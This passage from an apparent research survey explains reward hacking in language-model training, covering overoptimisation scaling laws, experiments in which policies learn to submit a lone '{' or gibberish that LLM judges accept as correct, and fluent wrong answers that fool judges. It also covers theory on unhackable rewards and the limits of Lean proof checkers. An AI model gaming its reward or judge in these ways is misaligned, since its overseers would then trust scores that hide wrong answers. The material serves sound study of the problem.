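Here *R* is the improvement in the gold score over the starting policy. The constant α determines how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation.

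The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola. The improvement peaks at α²/4β when *d* = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Losing the whole gain would take the best of about 200 billion, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Its curve peaks where log *d* equals α/β − 1, and in these experiments *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a long enough run will go past the peak.

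The best evidence for the best-of-*n* formula is that it held for up to 60,000 answers, although Gao and colleagues had chosen it after seeing results for only up to 1,000. They also found that β shrank smoothly as the proxy got larger, so bigger reward models could take more optimisation. Adding a KL penalty stopped the policy sooner but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

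Why does the gold score fall, rather than just level off? Random noise in the proxy can't explain it. If the proxy reward is the true reward *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed with mean zero, then an answer with proxy score *x* has an expected true reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X}=x] = x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

With equal variances, half of any apparent gain is real, so more selection still means better answers. The true reward falls only if the relation between proxy and quality changes as the policy moves. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, so the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy then produces answers far longer than any in that data. Gao and colleagues think such shifts account for most of the β term.

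Their experiment cannot detect any mistake that the gold model shares with the people whose choices it learned from, because the gold model defines quality. They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and advised caution in extrapolating the curves to systems that could.

### What later work changed

Quality can also decline with further optimisation when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites a theoretical result that quality inevitably rises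 and then falls for a broad class of methods like best-of-*n*.

Another change concerns data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but no clean formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, *K* is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and *p* is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A developer with little data gains nothing by letting the policy drift further and risks having it exploit the proxy, so *K* should grow only about as fast as the logarithm of *M*.

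More data therefore raises the limit very slowly. With *p* equal to 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of log *M* (R² = 0.992), but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. The tests selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy.

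Collecting fresh comparisons during training can also extend the useful range. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β*d* log *k* to the final score. Each doubling of the number of rounds would therefore add the same amount. The survey also reports that repeated retraining slows the decline, with smaller gains each time.

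### Accurate judges that make poor rewards

These curves might suggest choosing the judge that scores best on a held-out test. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested that approach on creative writing. Its gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes, and it agreed with 79% of the votes it hadn't seen. Smaller judges then learned to reproduce its verdicts, some by answering immediately and others by reasoning first.

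The judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often, at every size, than those that gave immediate verdicts. But the policies trained with immediate verdicts reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge in seven of eight matched comparisons.

A judge that agrees more often with the gold judge can still produce a worse policy, as happened in the runs with 4-billion-parameter judges. Training raised the reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy optimised against the trained judge peaked at a rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy optimised against the untrained judge stood at 542. The trained judge would have been the better choice if optimisation had stopped at the peak.

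This comparison may be biased because the gold judge gives immediate verdicts. Judges that work the same way may share more of its quirks, so policies trained with them could get better ratings without writing better stories. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and a small follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues treat the result as a gap between judging well and rewarding well in their set-up, not as evidence against reasoning.

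A similar mismatch occurred in mathematics. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on problems with known answers. A rule-based checker compared each answer with the reference, and an LLM judge rechecked the rejected answers to catch correct ones in an unusual format. With an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 using the rules alone.

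The researchers then fine-tuned that judge for the task. On a fixed set of the difficult leftover cases, it accepted 62% of the right answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. But after about 450 training iterations, the training reward rose sharply while the reward that GPT-4o assigned to samples from the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a lone "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the judge marked as correct. Even the best checkpoint scored only 55.6, so most of the benefit of using a judge was lost with the fine-tuned one.

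Policies given the same training with the off-the-shelf judge didn't learn to exploit it, though it too accepted such strings fairly often when the researchers tried them by hand. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit it, but a later study offers a simpler explanation.

### Which mistake a policy exploits first

Training can reinforce a mistake only if the policy makes it and the judge then accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure, the number of rewards a pattern can expect to earn in one training step:

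$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

A pattern's exposure is *N* × *p̂* × FPR, where *N* is the number of outputs per step, *p̂* is the share of the starting policy's outputs that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern. The runs used 256 outputs per step. A pattern that makes up 4% of the outputs and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns 256 × 0.04 × 0.6, or about 6 rewards per step. One that makes up 0.3% of the outputs and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 0.7. The judge's false-positive rate is higher on the second pattern, but the policy will probably exploit the first. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

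The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges compared its answers to math problems with a reference answer. Lyu and colleagues tracked 14 text patterns that contain no mathematical work, such as "{" or "Thought process:". On its own, the policy produced a match for any of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 outputs, so the exposure is below 0.03 even for a judge that accepts them all.

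The researchers therefore planted the patterns. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared at each share. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern without changing the judge.

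They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges, including three control runs in which they planted nothing. A pattern counted as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that showed it and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs, none of them controls. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2.

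Planted text made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, which is unnaturally high. Lyu and colleagues repeated the test with two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and either the false-positive rate or the frequency predicted the other, and they recorded their predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

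Four more runs tested what happens when a developer blocks one pattern by rule. Blocking the pattern that had been exploited first in an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before another pattern took its place. Exposure predicted which pattern would be exploited first in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate did not predict it in any of them.

Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation will start. According to the line fitted to the main runs, exploitation starts around step 45 for a pattern with an exposure of 6 and around step 140 for one with an exposure of 2. In the runs with two planted patterns, exploitation started about a third earlier than predicted, but still within the recorded margins.

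Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against two judges from Huang and colleagues, a fine-tuned model and its off-the-shelf base model. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the base model accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the base model in one, the only run in which the base model's highest exposure passed 1.92. Policy strength can't explain this difference, since the starting policies were identical. The fine-tuned judge was still more accurate on ordinary answers, but a test made up of ordinary answers doesn't measure how a judge handles strings that almost never occur in it.

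Exposure predicts only which pattern spreads first. Once that pattern fills most of the policy's outputs, another can still replace it if the judge accepts the other pattern more often and the policy still writes it occasionally. This happened in three of the six runs with two planted patterns. In a long run, the policy may therefore end up exploiting the judge's worst flaw, even if a more frequent pattern spread first.

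### Why hard prompts make exploitation likelier

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard prompts, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy prompts, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 went nowhere. The GRPO formula explains most of this. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the outputs to a prompt, the rewards of 1 and 0 have mean *q* and standard deviation √(*q*(1 − *q*)). An accepted output then gets the advantage

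$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

If a judge accepts only one output in a group of eight, that output has an advantage of 2.6, whereas if it accepts seven, each accepted output has an advantage of 0.38. In the actual runs, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about a fifth of the outputs on hard prompts and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so each successful trick pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on a hard prompt as on an easy one.

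A trick must also do better than the policy's other outputs. If the judge accepts it with probability *f*, its average advantage is

$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Suppose the judge accepts a certain trick 60% of the time. On a hard prompt where the judge accepts 20% of all outputs, the trick's average advantage is +1.0, so training makes it more common. On an easy prompt where the judge accepts 65% of all outputs, honest attempts are accepted more often than the trick, so its average advantage is about −0.1 and training slowly removes it.

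This fits some results that Gupta and Joshi collected. Training against a checker that wrongly accepted outputs containing "python" reduced a policy's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, a policy did not exploit it because the advantage from doing so was too low.

Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether their prompts were hard or easy. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge only in the run with hard prompts. The reverse happened in no pair. The hard and easy prompts also came from somewhat different collections of problems, but the difference in advantage remained within a single collection.

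Exposure is a weaker predictor of when exploitation will start if the training set-up changes. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with built-in loopholes. Policies that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach a 50% hacking rate. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the order of the prompts, the number of outputs per prompt and chance.

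Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from a few runs of a small model how each batch of outputs changes later behaviour. For eight new set-ups with a larger model, its estimate of when hacking typically starts was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up. Ordering the prompts from easy to hard made hacking worse, but they used the simulator to find an order for the same prompts that let training go on nearly twice as long before hacking took over.

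The false-positive rate also doesn't show whether a judge makes the same mistake across prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) uses 64 prompts, each with one wrong answer that the judge accepts, and varies how many prompts share the same wrong answer. The measured error rate stays constant, but sharing a wrong answer across prompts could either suppress or amplify hacking.

### Ordinary wrong answers

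A developer can filter out a lone "{", but fluent answers that contain a mistake are much harder to catch. A weak policy doesn't need to discover them because it already writes them often. Wang, whose experiments produced the 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 answer, trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K against judges that weren't given reference answers. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, about 76% of the smaller policy's early outputs were wrong, and the judge accepted about 27% of the wrong ones. At 64 outputs per step, the judge accepted about 13 wrong answers per step from the start of training.

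Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four runs each and no KL penalty. The table shows eight of them. AUC is the probability, before training, that the judge scores a right answer above a wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5. The share fooled is the drop in the judge's rejection rate for wrong answers, as a fraction of the rate before training. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers before training and 60% after, its rejection rate falls from 80% to 40%, so the share fooled is 0.5.

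| Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Judge acceptance, start → step 150 | Share fooled, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 0.99 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 0.98 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 0.85 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 0.67 |
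| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 0.37 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 0.97 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 0.41 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. Accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat with the best judge and fell with the weaker ones. In the worst case, the judge accepted every answer from a policy that was right 2% of the time, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy grew from 29 percentage points to 98. Self-play had also raised acceptance without improving accuracy, but here the judge was a separate model that didn't change during training.

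To check whether the training recipe was at fault, Wang also trained both policies on true labels. The larger policy improved by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's reward explains its lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero, so the judge's reward may not be why it failed to improve. But the recipe alone can't explain the falls to 2% and 9%, since accuracy barely changed under true labels.

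A developer who watched only the training outputs could have missed the problem, because their accuracy rose early on in 11 of the 12 combinations. But the policy chose its words partly at random during training, while the held-out test always took its most likely next word. In the four combinations Wang checked closely, the policy had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already favoured. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, for instance, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 23 points when it sampled words randomly, but by about 4 points, within the margin of error, when it didn't.

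Most of the answers that fooled the judges contained ordinary mistakes. Among 220 that Wang and an AI agent read, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. They were no longer than the wrong answers that the judges rejected. Some were specific to one judge. Answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge fooled a Llama model hardly more often than before training, while those learned against larger Qwen judges partly carried over to the Llama model.

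The mix of outputs a judge rewards at the start may partly explain why accuracy collapses with some judges and holds steady with others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) fixes initial acceptance at two thirds and varies the share of hacks. Correctness fell throughout while acceptance rose when the hack share was 0.5, but both rose when it was 0.1. Wang's runs look similar. By a rough calculation from the initial error rates, about two thirds of the smaller policy's accepted outputs were wrong under the OLMo-2 1B judge, compared with about 40% under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

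### Judge quality or the capability gap

Wang mainly asked what determines how deeply and how quickly a policy fools its judge. One possible answer is the gap in ability between the two. Wang cites Kenton and colleagues, who found that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Another possible answer is the judge's own quality, whatever policy it faces. If the gap matters, a judge that is safe today will need replacing as policies improve, but a good judge could stay useful for longer if its own quality matters instead.

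Better judges tended to be hacked less. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC and the share fooled was −0.69, with a 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14. Larger judges also did better than smaller ones from the same family, but judges of similar size differed widely between families. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share fooled was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

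For the pace, Wang had picked two comparisons before running them. In one, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy faced the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and in the other half of the comparison the 1.5-billion-parameter policy faced the 7-billion-parameter one. Wang measures the capability gap as

$$\text{gap} = \operatorname{logit}(\text{judge's AUC}) - \operatorname{logit}(\text{policy's accuracy}), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x)=\log\frac{x}{1-x}$$

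which gives 2.40 for the first combination and 1.49 for the second. If a wide gap protects the judge, the first should have held out at least as long. Instead, its share fooled reached one half after about 26 steps, compared with 90 in the second. The other planned comparison went the same way, with 19 steps against 37.

This suggests that the gap isn't the whole explanation, but 12 combinations can't settle the matter. There were only two policies, and for each one the gap is the judge's AUC rescaled, minus a constant, so ranking its judges by gap or by AUC gives the same order. Only comparisons between the policies can separate the two views. The share fooled correlated less with the gap (−0.30) than with AUC, but the interval for the difference between the correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the combinations as independent although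 they share judges and policies.

The experiment also barely tested a judge weaker than its policy, which is the case the gap view is mostly about. Only one judge was smaller than the policy it graded, and it came from a different model generation. The two were about equally able, since the judge solved 58.5% of the problems and the policy solved 61%. The policy fooled this judge almost completely, but a comparable judge of the policy's own size had done no better, so there was little room for the smaller judge to do worse.

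Other studies suggest that judge quality matters more. Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a weak judge to train policies of three sizes, the largest with at least 32 billion parameters, on medical requests. For all three, about 39% of the criteria the judge newly credited were credited wrongly at first, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points. Raychev and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter policy kept benefiting from larger judges even when the judges were already larger than the policy, which fits both views.

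Weakening the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did, can't separate the explanations either, because it lowers the judge's quality and also changes the gap. Wang also points to earlier work in which exploitation jumped once agents became capable enough. Policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters could both be below such a threshold, and no judge in Wang's study had more than 8 billion. Frontier models are far more capable than any policy in these experiments. A decisive test would train several policies of clearly different ability against the same set of judges, including some that are much worse at the task than the policies they grade.

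## Whether a judge that cannot be gamed is possible

In Wang's experiments, policies fooled the better judges less, but even the best judge came to accept more wrong answers. How good would a judge have to be before training couldn't exploit it at all? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a mathematical answer. They call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Writing *J*(π) for the average reward of policy π, this means that there are two policies, π and π′, with

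$$J_{\text{judge}}(\pi') > J_{\text{judge}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable judge's score can stay the same when quality improves, as long as it never rises when quality declines.

Their simplest example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if each policy is a fixed list of rooms. Although it leaves out the kitchen, no list scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner.

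### Why ranking answers correctly is not enough

Suppose a policy can answer the ibuprofen question in three ways. A full answer has a true value of 1.0, a vague but correct one 0.6 and a wrong one 0. The judge scores them 1.0, 0.3 and 0, so it ranks them correctly, and its only error is scoring the vague answer too low.

A policy that always gives the vague answer averages 0.3 with the judge and 0.6 in true value. A policy that gives the full answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the judge's score but lowers the true value, so the rewards are hackable.

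Any mixture with between 30% and 60% full answers has the same effect. Raising the judge's score for the vague answer toward 0.6 would narrow this range, but only a score of exactly 0.6 would eliminate it. At 0.59, a mixture with 59.5% full answers would still score higher than the vague answer and be worth less.

Such mixtures arise when a policy has to guess. Suppose the policy cannot determine whether ibuprofen is safe with the tablets. It can give the vague answer or a definite one that is right half the time. The judge catches every wrong guess, but guessing still scores 0.5 on average, compared with 0.3 for the vague answer, so training favors guessing.

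### The theorem and its exceptions

Skalse and colleagues prove that on the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies the same way. Only the constant case appears in their abstract. A constant reward is useless for training, so an unhackable judge would have to rank every possible policy exactly as the true reward does.

This is a very demanding condition. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum over its answers, so the judge's score for answer *y* to prompt *x* must have the form

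$$R_{\text{judge}}(x,y) = a\,R_{\text{true}}(x,y) + c(x), \qquad a > 0$$

The judge can score some prompts higher than others, because *c* may depend on the prompt, but *a* must be the same everywhere. A judge that ranked every answer perfectly but spread its scores twice as widely on medical questions as on stories would be hackable, since a policy could raise its overall score by making its medical answers slightly better and its stories worse by somewhat more.

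Ignoring bad policies doesn't help, because the theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set (roughly, a region where a policy can shift a little in any direction without leaving the set). The set of policies that score close to the best possible contains such a region, and so does the set of policies that nearly always choose the same action.

Finite sets of policies are an exception. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such set and any true reward, there is another reward that is unhackable but neither constant nor equivalent to the true one. Their proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies with different rewards become tied, just before their order would reverse. The definition of unhackable allows such ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies must not all lie on one line. If there are only two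 possible answers, for example, a policy is determined by how often it gives the first one, so any reward that isn't constant ranks the policies either exactly as the true reward does or in reverse.

The exception offers little practical help, because the proof starts from the true reward, which developers lack. It also doesn't make an existing judge safe. A model that always picks its most likely next word is deterministic, and there are finitely many such policies if answers have a maximum length, but a judge can still rank two of them in the wrong order. Suppose the model answers two prompts, each with the three possible answers from the ibuprofen example. Giving the vague answer to both averages 0.3 with the judge and 0.6 in true value. Giving one full answer and one wrong answer averages 0.5 on both, the same as the random mixture.

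Real language models don't fit the theorem exactly either, because a network with a fixed number of weights can't represent every possible policy. Skalse and colleagues show that hacking is avoidable for some infinite sets of policies without an open region, but not for others. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every real model can hack every judge, but it does mean a developer can't assume a judge is safe just because it ranks answers well.

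### From hackable to hacked

A hackable judge can still be good to train against. The judge in the ibuprofen example gives its highest score to the full answer, so a policy that perfectly optimised that score would always give the full answer, if it were able to. Suppose the policy starts with 90% vague answers, 5% full answers and 5% wrong answers. Its average score is 0.32, so full answers score 0.68 above average and wrong ones 0.32 below. Training makes full answers more common and wrong answers rarer, so the true value rises.

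Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling their definition "arguably too strict" and writing that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts harmless disagreements. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could do far more good by solving climate change, which would earn it no reward, but it is very unlikely to find a way to do so. Even so, they conclude that learned rewards can't be safely optimised, and recommend validating the resulting policy before using it. The recommendation is sensible, but the conclusion goes further than the theorem, which doesn't quantify the harm.

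The harm can be tiny, depending on how the judge scores the vague answer. If the score is 0.3, a policy change that raises the judge's score can reduce the true value by up to 0.3, but if it is 0.59, the loss is at most 0.01. In general, if a judge's scores are never off by more than *e*, an increase in its score can come with a loss of at most 2*e*. But real judges can be completely wrong about particular outputs, as when a fine-tuned math judge accepted a lone "{". The loss then depends on how often the policy comes to produce such outputs, although the ceiling on the gap between the judge's scores and the truth still limits how far acceptance can exceed accuracy.

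### Staying near a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. Under this definition, a reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's outputs. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy.

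One example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars are meant to reduce everyone's travel time. Average speed is a good proxy for this as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. But when trained to maximise average speed, the cars learned to block the highway's on-ramps, so highway traffic moved fast while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

By this definition, the judge in the ibuprofen example is not hackable, because the policy it scores highest is also the best one. But the definition would hardly cover Zhou's self-play experiment, in which the pass rate rose while accuracy stayed flat, even though that judge would have badly misled a developer who relied on it.

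The definition leads to a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation between the judge's score and the true reward on the reference policy's outputs, and measure both in standard deviations over those outputs. The judge's score is then *r* times the true reward plus an error, and the error averages zero with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). A new policy can raise its average error only by producing more of the outputs that the judge overrates, and this requires moving away from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

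$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{judge}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} - 1\right]$$

where the Δ terms are the improvements over the reference policy π₀. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much more often the new policy π gives its answers than the reference did.

Suppose the judge's scores follow a bell curve and correlate 0.8 with true quality. The new policy produces only the reference policy's highest-scoring answers, in their original proportions.

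| Answers kept | χ² | Rise in judge's score | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.80 | +0.25 |
| Top quarter | 3 | 1.27 | +0.29 |
| Top tenth | 9 | 1.76 | −0.06 |
| Top hundredth | 99 | 2.67 | −4.13 |

Even with a correlation as high as 0.8, the guarantee no longer holds by the time selection reaches the top tenth of answers. True quality may well keep improving beyond that point. If the judge's errors were ordinary random noise, keeping the top hundredth would raise true quality by about 2.1 standard deviations. The formula covers the worst case, in which the errors are concentrated in the answers the policy moves towards. That case is worth taking seriously because training pushes the policy towards high scores.

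The result also supports changing the usual KL penalty. The χ² penalty averages how many times as likely the policy has made each answer, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. An answer that has become 1,000 times as likely enters the average as about 7 under KL and 999 under χ². The χ² penalty therefore does more to discourage gibberish that the reference policy would almost never write.

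Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference policy's true reward was 16.37. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with χ² to 16.94. The difference between the results for the two penalties is smaller than the spread between runs with KL. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which an ordinary developer couldn't do. They didn't train a policy on the large reward model for comparison, because they found that a policy could hack that model too with enough optimisation.

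The price of this restraint is that the policy can't improve much. The guaranteed gain is never more than

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.8, this is half the square root of χ², so the largest gain that can be guaranteed for a policy that stays within a χ² of 1 is half a standard deviation. In the experiment, the best restrained policy gained 0.57 points, while the unrestrained one lost 7.21.

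The penalty also treats brilliant answers and gibberish alike if both are rare. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent answer once in a million attempts, and training makes the policy give it half the time. Then χ² is about 250,000, and at a correlation of 0.8 the judge's score would have to rise by 300 standard deviations to keep the guarantee. If the reference policy never gives the answer, the guarantee doesn't apply at all. The penalty therefore limits improvement most on hard tasks, where good answers are rare. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy exists but no policy has a positive guarantee. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the approach by training against a set of proxies that correlate with the true reward, so that the policy relies less on any single one.

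### Proof checkers

Mathematics has a kind of judge that persuasion doesn't affect. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two functions of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. The proofs show that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power.

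Both proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof is a chain of steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows by fixed rules. Confident wording and a professional layout don't affect the result. The kernel would immediately reject the sum 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, which fooled an LLM judge. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond what journals normally require.

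A proof checker is consistent with the theorem about unhackable rewards. If the developer wants only a valid proof of a particular statement, the checker's verdict is the true reward, which the theorem allows. If the developer wants anything more, such as a proof that people can learn from, the verdict no longer matches the true reward. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, remarks that most of the AI-written mathematics papers OpenAI released in October were hard to read, even for experts.

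The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such claims, mentions a past soundness bug, a type of flaw that can let a false proof through. A policy could in principle learn to exploit such a flaw, but developers can fix a specific bug in a small program much more easily than they can correct a language model's tendency to favor plausible text.

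Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one people intended. To state VP ≠ VNP formally, someone has to define the permanent, the circuits that compute it and how to measure their size. If the definition of a circuit accidentally left out multiplication, the theorem would be true but much easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports about 73,000 lines of Lean code for Anthropic's proof and 440,000 for OpenAI's. Lean's kernel can check the steps of the proof, but people have to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on.

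This work is manageable if people write the statement themselves. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes a team of AI agents that produced a Lean proof of the theorem in under two weeks. People wrote only the one-line statement, and a separate program confirmed that it matched the version in Lean's standard library. If a policy writes both the statement and the proof, it can earn the reward by proving something easier.

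Lean's acceptance of a formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof it was translated from is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model silently corrected the mistake and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem is true, but a reader who concluded from Lean's acceptance that the original proof was correct would have been wrong.

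### Why ordinary text has no proof checker

A proof checker works because the rules for a valid proof are complete and everything they apply to is in the text. Most writing fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

Whether advice about ibuprofen is correct depends on facts outside the text, such as how ibuprofen interacts with the patient's other drugs and whether the patient has kidney disease. A formal proof could show that the advice follows from a list of medical facts, but someone would still have to check that the list is true, complete and relevant to this patient. A summary's source is available, so a program can check whether a quotation or number appears in it. But a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead by leaving out the main point, which depends on what the reader needs the summary for.

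Essays are even further from anything Lean could check, because there is no statement to prove. An essay may be meant partly to persuade, so a judge unaffected by persuasion would fail to measure some of its quality. It is difficult to reward persuasion through good reasons without also rewarding a confident tone or an invented source, and no one has written rules that separate good persuasion from bad in every case.

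Translating ordinary text into a formal language first would still leave a judgment that can be gamed. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing, so that the translation keeps its meaning, is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. Many particular sentences are easy to translate. But mathematicians take unusual care to be precise, and phrases like "a moving story" or "suitable for a beginner" would be harder to formalize. A person or a model has to decide what such a phrase means, and a policy can learn to exploit that decision as it would any other judgment. In theoretical results on debate, the judge works with an opponent's criticism instead of a formal translation.

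## Scores and rubrics for requests without an answer key

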